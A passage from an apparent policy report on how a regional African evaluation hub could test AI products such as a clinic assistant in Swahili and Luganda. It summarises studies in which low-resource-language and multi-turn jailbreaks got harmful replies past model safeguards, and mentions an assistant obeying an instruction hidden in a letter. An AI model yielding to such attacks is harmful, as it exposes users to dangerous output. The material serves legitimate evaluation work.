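Even the low disagreement in Swahili may make the judge look more accurate than it is, because raters could see its verdicts while they marked. The Japanese team recommended hiding them in future. Their figures also show why an overall disagreement rate can mislead. Human raters found 111 of 800 Japanese replies unacceptable, but the judge accepted 59 of those. It never rejected a reply that people accepted, so reviewers could have skipped the replies it rejected. That would have saved them little work, because there were only 52.

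The next joint test covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, again including Swahili, with two AI judges instead of one. Raters also recorded whether the agent kept to the user's language, made sense, invented details and acted consistently with its own explanation. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the two judges disagreed with human raters on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and were more lenient in most languages. An agent's record of actions is longer than a chat reply and harder to mark, which probably explains part of the increase in disagreement.

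Akinode and colleagues provide the best comparison of AI and human marking across African languages. Three native speakers marked each of 1,500 replies, and the majority verdict counted. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with that verdict on 80% of the Swahili replies, but on only 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did somewhat better in Amharic and Yoruba and slightly worse in Swahili. Their average agreement across six languages was still only 70% and 68%.

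A hub can use an AI judge if it also measures the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge rejects 20 of 500 replies as dangerous, and clinicians find five more dangerous ones in a random 100 of the 480 it accepted. The hub would estimate 24 dangerous replies among the 480, for a total of 44 instead of 20. The estimate is rough, since five in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. For a set of only 500 cases, it would be better to have clinicians mark everything.

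### Keeping part of the set secret

The hub might compromise between open and private test sets by publishing 100 of the 500 cases and hiding the rest. The published cases would let suppliers check that their products read the format correctly. *BALSAM* (2025), an Arabic benchmark, uses a similar division, with 37,000 hidden test items and 15,000 for development.

Hidden cases don't stay hidden for long, because the hub has to send them to the supplier's system to run the test. The hub's contract can forbid the supplier from storing them, and the hub can replace 100 cases each year. If the assistant then scores 95% on the 400 old cases and 80% on the new ones, either the old cases have leaked or the new ones are harder. Running a different product on both groups would help show which.

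### How many cases a language needs

Suppose the hub wants to know whether the assistant is really less accurate in Luganda than in Swahili. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). If it uses separate, independent cases for each language, the number it needs per language is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

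Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *p̄* is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. Telling 80% from 70% takes (1.200 + 0.512)² ÷ 0.01, or about 293 cases per language. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,094, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the number of cases. With 500 cases per language, the hub could reliably detect a gap of about 7.5 points.

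Matched translations can reduce these numbers. Some cases are easy in any language and some are hard in any language, and with separate sets one language may happen to get more of the hard ones. If the same cases appear in both, this kind of luck cancels out. Only the cases where the results differ, right in one language and wrong in the other, tell the hub anything about the gap between the languages. If *d* is the share of such cases and *g* is the gap in accuracy, the number of pairs is

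*n* = [1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²)]² ÷ *g*²

If the assistant gets 15% of the cases right only in Swahili and 5% right only in Luganda, then *d* is 20%, *g* is 10%, and the hub needs about 155 matched cases.

| Accuracy in the two languages | Separate cases, per language | Matched cases, if results differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 293 | 155 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 | 626 |

How much matching reduces the sample depends on how closely results in the two languages are correlated. If Swahili results did not help predict Luganda results, the two would differ on 38% of cases in the first row and the hub would need about 296 pairs, so matching would not reduce the sample at all. Matching also makes translation errors more dangerous, because a clumsy Luganda translation lowers the score just as a weak assistant would. Comparisons between two products are matched automatically,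 because both products answer the same cases.

All these numbers assume independent cases. If test writers create 100 patient cases and describe each in five ways, the assistant will tend to get all five descriptions right or all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 500 descriptions carry about as much information as 167 independent ones (500 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). Some published test sets are far smaller. One Hausa set in the audit by Onuoha and colleagues has 14 questions, so each answer moves the score by about seven points.

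With 1,094 cases in each language, the benchmarks that Segun and colleagues propose would need over 27,000 cases, which would cost about $1.1 million at the prices in the hub's budget. Using fewer cases in most languages could save much of that, but the tests in those languages would then detect only gaps of 10 points or more.

### What existing benchmarks measure

A hub can borrow methods, and sometimes questions, from benchmarks that already exist.

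| Benchmark | Languages | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *AfroBench* (2023) | 64 African languages | 15 language tasks from 22 datasets |
| AfroBench-Lite | 14 African languages | Seven tasks, including translation, mathematics and reading |
| *TukaBench* | Seven African languages | 986 prompts per language, mainly on refusing harmful requests |
| GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* | African languages, led by Swahili and Hausa | Safety risks in African settings |
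| LAraBench | Arabic | 33 language and speech tasks from 61 datasets |
| *BALSAM* | Arabic | 78 tasks in 14 categories, about 52,000 items |

On AfroBench-Lite, Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 81% in English and 67% across the African languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 80% and 67%, while Gemma 3, which is free to download, averaged 80% and 53%. These models are at least a year behind the current ones, and some of the English scores look wrong, as described above. Gemma 3's larger drop still matters to a supplier who wants to save money by running the assistant on a small free model, because an English demonstration would hide most of the loss in accuracy. In AfroBench itself, older models trained for a single task beat every general-purpose model tested.

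The GSMA benchmark, a joint project with Zindi, is closer to everyday risks, but its eight largest languages make up 95% of it, led by Swahili (33%), Hausa (22%) and Yoruba (14%). Luganda isn't among the eight, so a regional hub's Luganda cases would probably add more than another Swahili set.

The survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) found that large commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did better than smaller models built specially for Arabic. Those results are from 2025, so a hub should rerun the comparison before advising a ministry to prefer either type. A model could also rank high on all of BALSAM's tasks, which include summarising, question answering, translation, creative writing and reasoning, and still misunderstand a nurse who speaks Sudanese Arabic.

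BALSAM describes itself as a joint effort of academic and governmental institutions across the Middle East and beyond, which makes it the closest Arabic example of shared testing. Its platform uses a Saudi government web address, and the Saudi state owns the company behind the ALLaM model. Neighbouring countries that wanted to rely on BALSAM's rankings would therefore have reason to ask who can see the hidden questions.

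### Refusing harmful requests

In 2023, harmful requests in Zulu could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Developers have since fixed much of this weakness. When Marx and Dunaiski (2026) re-tested newer models, as summarised by Onuoha and colleagues, single translated requests mostly failed, but longer conversations still produced harmful replies in roughly 42% to 71% of attempts, depending on the model and language. Translation quality explained most of the remaining difference between languages. A poorly translated attack may fail only because the model can't understand it, so a hub with weak translators could report a product as safer than it is.

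Akinode and colleagues found that 16 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, refused an average of 78% of harmful requests in English and 63% in African languages. The share of harmful replies was nearly the same, at 16% in English and 17% in African languages. Most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise, from 6% to 20%, in replies that neither helped nor refused, usually because the model seemed to have misunderstood the request.

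Newer models generally did better on both counts, though one that understood Amharic better also gave slightly more harmful answers. Evaluators who count only harmful replies would miss these misunderstandings. For the clinic assistant, the marking sheet should separate wrong answers from irrelevant ones, because a nurse will probably notice an irrelevant answer and ask again.

Mixed-language prompts can also weaken a model's safeguards, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body.

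Some subjects have almost no existing material. The datasets that Onuoha and colleagues audited contained nothing on self-harm or sexual matters written by native speakers in Hausa or Swahili. Nurses will ask the clinic assistant about suicidal patients and sexual assault, so the hub would have to write these cases with clinicians who have treated such patients. The tests should also include ordinary questions about overdoses and poisons, since an assistant that refuses to answer them is dangerous too.

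### Who controls the test

Writing good test questions doesn't give a country control over how others use them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of all ten NAAIMES members in three joint tests. African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks, while outside institutions controlled computing, access to models and scoring rules. Projects that designed their own evaluations but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent.

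Kenya's role in the joint tests grew. In the multilingual test its staff mainly checked and marked Swahili material, and in the test of agents they also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models in either test, but they note that this doesn't show whether it could have. Several richer members also let Singapore run the models in the multilingual test, so the division of work depended on who led the test as well as who had money.

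The hub can afford this kind of independence for most of its tests because they need little computing. It should hold its own test cases, run them itself and keep every reply. If it uses an AI judge, it should choose a freely downloadable model and keep a copy, even if a commercial model scores slightly better. A company can withdraw a commercial model at any time. For example, xAI retired two models while Akinode and colleagues were testing them. If the hub lost its judge halfway through a year, it could no longer tell whether a change in the Luganda score came from the assistant or from the marking.

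## Testing systems where they will be used

An AI clinic assistant can pass its Swahili and Luganda tests and still cause harm where the phone has no signal and the nearest hospital is a day away. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that AI safety institutes mostly miss harms of this kind. Liz Orembo works for the policy research group Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy.

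### Orembo's argument

Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people, helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computers. Deployment risks arise after release from how the system, the institution running it and the surrounding society interact. They include discrimination, surveillance, failures in local languages and decisions that people can't challenge.

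Her second premise is that safety institutes concentrate on model risks, using access that developers grant voluntarily. Their methods also assume that working courts, data protection authorities, reliable electricity, formal employment records and an active press will deal with later problems. A published report about a faulty product leads to a lawsuit or a fine in a country that has all these, but may change nothing in a country that lacks them. A model can therefore pass every institute's tests and still cause harm elsewhere without being altered.

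Orembo concludes that African countries need to produce their own evidence. The 54 countries can't each build an institute, so she proposes a regional one that works through the African Union and involves community organisations, which often hear about harms before officials do.

Credit scoring is one of her examples. Suppose a lender trains a model on its repayment records. A market trader in Kampala who earns cash has no payslip, so the model gives the trader a low score or none. A benchmark made from the lender's past loans won't reveal the mistake, because it contains only people who got loans. The model could be accurate for all of them and still reject thousands of traders who would have repaid. To find these errors, the lender would have to make small loans to a random sample of the people it normally rejects.

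Lenders may not need payslips either. In Egypt, Bryan, Karlan and Osman ran a randomised trial in which a machine-learning model used psychometric data, such as answers to questions about attitudes, to predict which borrowers would do well with a large loan. The predictions were accurate, according to *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)* from J-PAL, a research network based at MIT that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.

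Orembo's argument needs two qualifications. First, the institutes have begun to address her concerns, since the NAAIMES joint tests covered fraud and data leaks in Swahili. But those tests used set tasks without real banks or customers, so her main point stands. Second, banks turned away informal workers long before they had AI. If a lender rejected 70% of traders when it used paper forms and rejects 60% now that it uses software, the software has improved matters, and the remaining problem may be one for the central bank. Evaluators who looked only at the 60% would blame the software for the whole problem.

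### What a small hub should do first

Orembo accepts that the risks of advanced models are legitimate concerns, and some African researchers consider them urgent. Research ICT Africa's webinar report, *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, lists cybercrime, financial malpractice and the manipulation of public opinion among the continent's risks, and notes that weak cybersecurity leaves many countries exposed. At the webinar, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI described prompting an AI agent, Moremi Bio, to design toxic substances with no safeguards in place. His paper on the experiment warned that people with little technical expertise could misuse such systems. Designing a toxic substance is still several steps from producing a weapon, but developers in the region can evidently encounter these dangers themselves.

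Deployment tests can't catch every harm, because some harms come from systems that no local institution deployed. A ministry has nothing to submit for testing in these cases. For example, someone could use a powerful model to attack a mobile-money company, or to fill Hausa or Arabic messaging groups with forged recordings before an election, in a country whose government never bought the model.

A small hub should still start with products in use. The institutes in London and Tokyo already study advanced models, but they are unlikely to test an assistant in Ugandan clinics. Developers can refuse a new hub access to unreleased models, whereas a ministry about to buy a product can insist on a test. Of the hub's 12 tests a year, ten could examine products and two could examine misuse in local languages. A misuse test could check whether a widely available model writes convincing scam messages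 in Luganda and whether phone companies' filters stop them. The hub could leave tests related to biological weapons to institutes with secure facilities. If members' security agencies reported more AI-assisted attacks, the board could change the split between product and misuse tests.

### Building the test

*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots from HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, with Meta's Llama model on 200 questions about maternal health and vaccination. Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers on a five-point scale, and HelpMum's maternal health model scored 4.9% higher overall than Meta's. That result helps a supplier choose a model, though HelpMum was judging its own products. The test didn't measure whether mothers understood the answers or took their children to be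 vaccinated, which is where a deployment test has to begin.

IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) advises governments to evaluate the service rather than the technology. IDinsight is a research organisation that helps governments and charities measure their programmes. For the clinic assistant, the evaluators could begin by writing down four things:

- the user, a nurse who has a smartphone but has never used a chatbot
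- the task, deciding within a ten-minute consultation whether to refer a feverish child
- the institution, a rural health centre with no doctor and an ambulance that often lacks fuel
- the worst outcome, a child with meningitis whom the nurse sends home on the assistant's advice.

The last item determines the main measurement, which here is missed emergencies.

The baseline is again nurses working without the assistant, but J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) also recommends comparing AI with other solutions. The hub could give a third group of nurses a laminated card of danger signs, which needs no battery. If the card works as well as the assistant, the ministry can avoid paying for the subscription.

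The evaluators then test the assistant on the nurses' own phones, using the clinic's connection. They try voice input with a generator running and a child crying, and they take details from handwritten health cards that may lack the patient's weight. They check whether the assistant recommends drugs that the clinic doesn't stock. Translation needs particular care. Orembo mentions a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which described machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides.

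Conditions like these can make an assistant with a good laboratory score much less useful. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of the benchmark cases correctly, but in the clinic only 70% of its replies arrive before the patient leaves. If the connection fails equally often for easy and hard cases, nurses get a correct answer in time in about 67% of consultations (0.95 × 0.70).

The hardest part to observe is what nurses do when the assistant is wrong. A senior doctor might filter out bad advice, but a nurse in a village health centre may feel bound to follow it because it seems to come from the health department. Iqbal Dhaliwal, the director of J-PAL, raised this concern about India in Hindustan Times' *Feel-good vs do-good AI*. Evaluators can measure the effect safely with invented patients. For example, they could give 40 nurses ten cases each, with wrong advice in two of the ten. If nurses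 follow the wrong advice in 24 of those 80 cases, the rate is 30%. At that rate, an assistant that misses 3% of emergencies would lead nurses to mishandle about nine emergencies in every 1,000 (0.03 × 0.30). The ministry can compare that figure with the number of emergencies that the assistant catches and nurses would miss on their own. In practice, nurses may follow wrong advice more often than the test shows, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

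Usage figures are a poor substitute for testing a system where it will be used. Dhaliwal cites a WhatsApp chatbot for Kenyan entrepreneurs. About 85% of them used it, but their profits and revenue didn't seem to rise. IDinsight suggests that ministries track consultation times, how many tasks people complete and how often staff override the system. A high override rate may mean that nurses are correcting bad advice or ignoring good advice, so clinicians need to review a sample. IDinsight also warns that an independent evaluator who repeats a vendor's claims is worse than none, because officials then believe that someone has checked the claims.

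Complaints and appeals need their own log, with the date, the product version, the complaint and its outcome. If a lender rejects 1,000 applicants, 40 appeal and 20 win, the 50% success rate may overstate the share of all rejections that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A credit officer should therefore also review a random 100 of the 960 who didn't appeal. If there are no complaints, customers may not know how to complain. Evaluators can check by filing a few complaints themselves and timing the replies.

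After a supplier updates the model, the hub can repeat the planted-error exercise in a day or two and return to the clinics only if the results have changed. Kenya's Communications Authority already runs a regulatory sandbox for trying out new AI applications under supervision, and it would be a sensible place to start.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from either region on an AI system in use comes from 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the officer's notes during a consultation and shows a green, yellow (minor problem) or red (serious concern) signal, which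 the officer can ignore.

The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days later. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officers didn't (2.0%).

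After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment mattered because some clinics enrolled far more patients in one group than the other. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish any benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the 23% as a statistically insignificant decrease in failures, but the raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

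The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. No regional hub could afford a trial of that size for each product.

The officers' records did improve. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits similarly found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Better records don't guarantee healthier patients, and the trial couldn't measure an average benefit. But the tool may well have helped one baby. Vyonne Njeri, an officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that a yellow signal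 had led her to listen to the baby's heart and find a probable defect.

The doctors also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red signals. They judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so they did not fully follow at least 723 sound recommendations. The doctors thought the officers' decisions were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. In this setting, staff failing to follow good advice was a much more common problem than bad advice, and a more accurate model alone would not have fixed it.

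Agweyu and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in rural or public clinics. Penda already audits its officers, so a weaker clinic might have more to gain from the tool, but it might also lack the electronic records the tool needs. Penda received computing credits and technical advice from OpenAI, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, though the researchers report that OpenAI had no role in the study.

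### A trial in Sierra Leonean schools

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. The researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade, 24 of 48 in total, to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils shared a device in pairs, and their teachers introduced the topic, led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups had the same training. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

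Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, about enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

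Pupils who started out stronger gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation above the average starting level. If the same trend holds below the average, a pupil who started one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06. A product with a good average effect could therefore do little for the struggling children a ministry wants to help.

Six weeks into the trial, Google updated the model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each version. Agweyu and colleagues tested a model from May 2025 and published a year later, when newer ones were available. The Center for Global Development suggests that researchers look for early measures that reliably predict final results. For the clinic assistant, one candidate is the share of sick children whom nurses refer correctly. But at Penda, notes improved while patient outcomes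 were uncertain, which suggests that an early measure can improve without a detectable benefit to patients.

### The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact

The Alliance could pay for trials that a hub can't fund itself. J-PAL announced it in Cape Town in September 2025 (J-PAL, 2025) and runs it with IDinsight, according to iAfrica. The Alliance is also meant to share practical findings and keep a record of who is studying what, according to IDRC. That record would help a hub avoid repeating a trial that someone else has already funded.

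The most visible outputs so far are studies in progress and a playbook. J-PAL's Project AI Evidence, which shares the Alliance's main funders, has funded eight studies, according to MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*. One examines a tool from the company EIDU that helps Kenyan teachers find gaps in pupils' learning and adapt their lessons. Another, also in Kenya, tests whether an AI tool can identify job seekers' overlooked skills and help them find work. None of the eight appears to have published results yet. In its playbook, published in February 2026, J-PAL acknowledges that few studies have been completed so far. In farming, J-PAL is funding a Kenyan evaluation of Nuru, an app that helps smallholders diagnose plant diseases, but lists no findings.

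To get this money, a hub would need a researcher in or close to J-PAL's network to lead the study. J-PAL's *PAIE RFP Overview* (2025) limits applications to these researchers, although they may bring in outside collaborators.

Another route for health projects is Evidence for AI in Health, whose partners include J-PAL and the African Population and Health Research Center. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* (2026) invited locally led studies of AI tools that support frontline health workers. According to CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, grants of up to $1 million cover early studies of usability, workflow and safety, and grants of up to $3 million cover trials that measure effects on health. A trial grant can equal the hub's entire annual budget, so the hub should do the early studies itself and pass the most promising products on to researchers who can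 run full trials.

### Using a neighbour's result

If Liberia's education ministry reads the result from Sierra Leone, it may be tempted to buy Gemini lessons without running its own trial, because the countries share a border and both teach in English.

Evidence from Nigeria is somewhat encouraging. Researchers ran a randomised trial of a six-week after-school programme in nine public secondary schools in Edo State, according to VoxDev. Pupils used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance, and The Decoder reported that their scores rose by the equivalent of almost two years of learning. Supervised AI lessons have thus raised scores in two West African countries.

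According to the World Bank, the researchers attribute the Nigerian gain to the whole package of structured prompts, curriculum, teachers and group work, and say they can't isolate the chatbot's effect. If Liberia bought the chatbot without the teacher training, it would have little evidence that the chatbot worked. The two trials also differ on who benefits: in Nigeria, girls started behind boys and caught up, while in Sierra Leone the stronger pupils pulled further ahead. The trials used different subjects, products and timetables, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

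Liberia can make a rough forecast from the Sierra Leonean figures:

expected gain = 0.258 + 0.195 × (average starting score in Liberia, in standard deviations from Sierra Leone's average)

If Liberian pupils start half a standard deviation lower, the expected gain falls to about 0.16. This assumes that starting scores are the only relevant difference and that the trend is a straight line, and neither is certain. A Liberian trial with 48 classes would have about a one in four chance of detecting a gain of 0.16. It would need roughly 200 classes for an 80% chance.

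The ministry could start with cheaper checks by testing pupils' starting level, counting working devices and running the lessons in four schools for a month. If attendance, use and starting scores resemble those in Port Loko, it can reasonably rely on the neighbour's trial. Otherwise, it should run its own trial before buying for the whole country.

For the clinic assistant, different findings travel differently.

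| Finding in the first country | When a neighbour can rely on it | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a letter | It uses the same version and settings | After an update |
| The assistant gives correct advice in Swahili | Dialect, treatment rules and drug names match | If any of them differs |
| Nurses notice wrong advice | Training, workload and supervision are similar | In most new health systems |
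| Fewer children come back still ill | Usual care, common diseases and transport to hospital are also similar | If any of them differs |

A mutual recognition agreement can save a supplier from repeating laboratory tests in a second country, but the health ministry there still won't know whether its nurses will use the system the way nurses in the first country do.

### Consent and protection

The trial in Nairobi shows how much protection even a low-risk study needs. The researchers told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, and patients then gave written consent before seeing the officer. Guardians consented for children, and patients aged 12 to 18 also agreed themselves. Software removed names, contact details and identity numbers before the model processed the notes. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national research commission approved the study. Kenya's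 medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit, so the hub can't assume that a regulator will check such a tool before nurses use it.

The researchers had to report any death or other serious event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Patients had 33 serious events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

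The study excluded patients who needed emergency treatment and anyone whose impaired mental capacity prevented consent. This protected them, but the trial therefore provides little evidence about the emergencies that matter most for the clinic assistant. A hub would have to study those emergencies using invented patient cases, or by running the assistant on past records without showing nurses its advice.

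In Sierra Leone, parents and teachers consented, pupils agreed to take part, and software removed personal details from the recorded conversations. Because the researchers assigned whole classes, a pupil who refused might still have had to sit through the lesson. A hub running such a trial should offer an ordinary lesson at the same time for pupils who refuse.

Orembo's list of harms includes digital identity schemes that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, and trials can have the same fault. A mother may agree because she thinks the nurse will otherwise not see her child. Someone other than the nurse should ask her, in Luganda and aloud if she doesn't read, and explain that she will get the same care if she says no. The hub should also protect nurses by reporting results only for groups. If it tells their employer who followed the planted wrong advice, nurses will behave differently in the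 next test.

Lending trials can also harm applicants whom the lender would normally reject, since those who fail to repay a test loan could be left in debt with a damaged credit record. The lender can reduce this risk by keeping the loans small, capping the charges and agreeing not to report missed payments to credit bureaus.

If the hub runs one trial in Kenya and Uganda, it needs ethical approval in both countries, but a single safety board with members from each can monitor all the patients. The hub should write down in advance what would make it pause the trial. If the board thinks the clinic assistant's advice may have contributed to even one death, the hub should switch the assistant off in every clinic until the board has reviewed the case.

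## Running a test, from access to published result

Uganda's health ministry wants to sign a contract for the clinic assistant in four months, and asks the hub how many emergencies the assistant misses in Luganda and Swahili. A test takes the hub about two months, which leaves time to negotiate with the supplier and, if the assistant does badly, to run one retest.

### Intake and conflicts of interest

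A test manager at the hub first finds out what the product consists of. The supplier in Nairobi wrote the instructions, the filters and the phone app, but the replies come from a language model that an American company runs on its own servers. The supplier can show the hub the parts it wrote, but it has only a paying customer's access to the model, so the hub may need a second agreement with the American developer.

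The manager then asks everyone who will work on the test, including the clinicians who write and mark the cases, to declare any jobs, shares or fees from the past two years that connect them to the supplier, the developer or a competitor. Competitors are included because a clinician who owns shares in a rival company could gain if this product fails. Excluding everyone with a slight connection might leave no Luganda-speaking paediatricians, so the hub could bar people with money at stake from marking and publish the smaller interests in the report.

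The supplier will probably send its own test results too. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, has criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The hub can use the supplier's results to decide where to look first, but shouldn't count them in its own score.

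### The agreement with the supplier

The contract has to give the hub enough time. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of serious risks. Developers often allow less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can find obvious weaknesses but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. A clinic assistant is simpler to test, but 20 business days with one unchanged version is still a sensible minimum.

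The supplier may worry that an evaluator who has read its instructions will carry the ideas to the next company the hub tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that close automatically, logs of who opened which file, and access limited to what each person's job requires. They also suggest that the supplier appoint one employee to deal with the evaluators.

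None of this should give the supplier a veto over the findings. The supplier could ask the hub to leave out a trade secret, and the hub could hold back the details of an unrepaired security flaw for, say, 90 days. But if clinics in Kenya already use the assistant and the hub finds that it doubles children's doses of a malaria drug, the contract must allow the hub to warn Kenya's health ministry the same day.

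### Three levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the hub opens an account and pays for the public service as a clinic would. It can then measure how the product behaved on the test dates with all its safeguards on, which is most of what Uganda's ministry wants to know. It can't easily find out why. If the assistant won't answer a question about poisoning, for example, the hub can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the reply. Usage limits may also prevent the hub from asking enough questions.

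With extended access, the developer supplies a version of the model with its filters off or without its training to refuse harmful requests. The hub can then separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. For example, the unprotected version might write convincing scam messages in Luganda while the public version refuses nearly every request. Users' safety would then depend on the safeguards, and the evaluators should spend their remaining time trying to defeat them. If the unprotected version can't write passable Luganda, the danger is small for now.

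Some developers also reveal the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If the assistant must answer "refer" or "treat", a single query may show that it gives "refer" a probability of 70%. Without these probabilities, the hub could ask the question 100 times and still know the figure only to within about nine percentage points.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Even the lowest includes a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, filters that evaluators can switch off, and the model's written reasoning. A hub with an ordinary customer account would have less access than that, which is acceptable for testing a clinic assistant but not for judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

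The third option is a model with open weights, which the hub can download and run on its own server. The hub can keep the same version for years and test it without sending hidden cases to anyone. It can also examine the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues expect this kind of access to produce the most accurate results, but note that outside evaluators have not yet tried it on closed models.

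However, a local copy of the model lacks the instructions and filters that the supplier adds to its live service. The supplier may also run a compressed version to save money. NAAIMES warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, and recommends comparing early results with published scores. The hub should therefore also run some of its test cases on the supplier's live service.

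### What a regional hub can offer or demand

Outside evaluators can often only send ordinary queries to the leading models, and even that is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets much more access. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A hub in Nairobi can't expect American companies to give it similar access just because it asks.

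No government or institute in Africa or the Middle East appears to have published an agreement of this kind, though some governments may have agreements they haven't announced. Rwanda has a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, but neither party lists testing among the main areas of cooperation. Anthropic describes support for the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths, and for software developers in government. The Government of Rwanda calls it a framework for technical support, training and the use of AI in public services. Rwanda could ask for extended access for a regional hub when the memorandum comes up for renewal, since Anthropic will then want something from Rwanda as well.

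Neighbouring states could also buy together. If five ministries each planned to spend $100,000 a year on the assistant, their joint contract would be worth $500,000. The supplier in Nairobi would accept a good deal of testing for that, but the American developer of the underlying model might not notice. The ministries could therefore give extra points in the tender to products whose underlying model the hub can examine, which would give the supplier a reason to press the developer for access or switch to an open model. The extra points should be few, because an open model that the hub can examine may still be worse at Luganda.

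A market entry rule reaches further because it also covers private clinics. Several states could refuse to license clinical AI software until a competent laboratory has tested it. A foreign company might leave a small market rather than comply, and patients would lose a useful product. States can reduce this risk by demanding only the access needed for the licensing decision. For the clinic assistant, that might be a paid account and notice of every update, which would cost the supplier very little.

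The hub's best offer to large developers may be its test material. The Frontier Model Forum lists extra expertise among the reasons its member companies use outside assessors, and few companies employ Luganda-speaking paediatricians. The hub could give a developer a detailed analysis of its model's mistakes, and the 100 cases the hub retires each year, in return for extended access. The developer could train on the retired cases without spoiling the current set. The hub should offer every developer the same terms so that it doesn't help one competitor against the others.

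### The plan and the run

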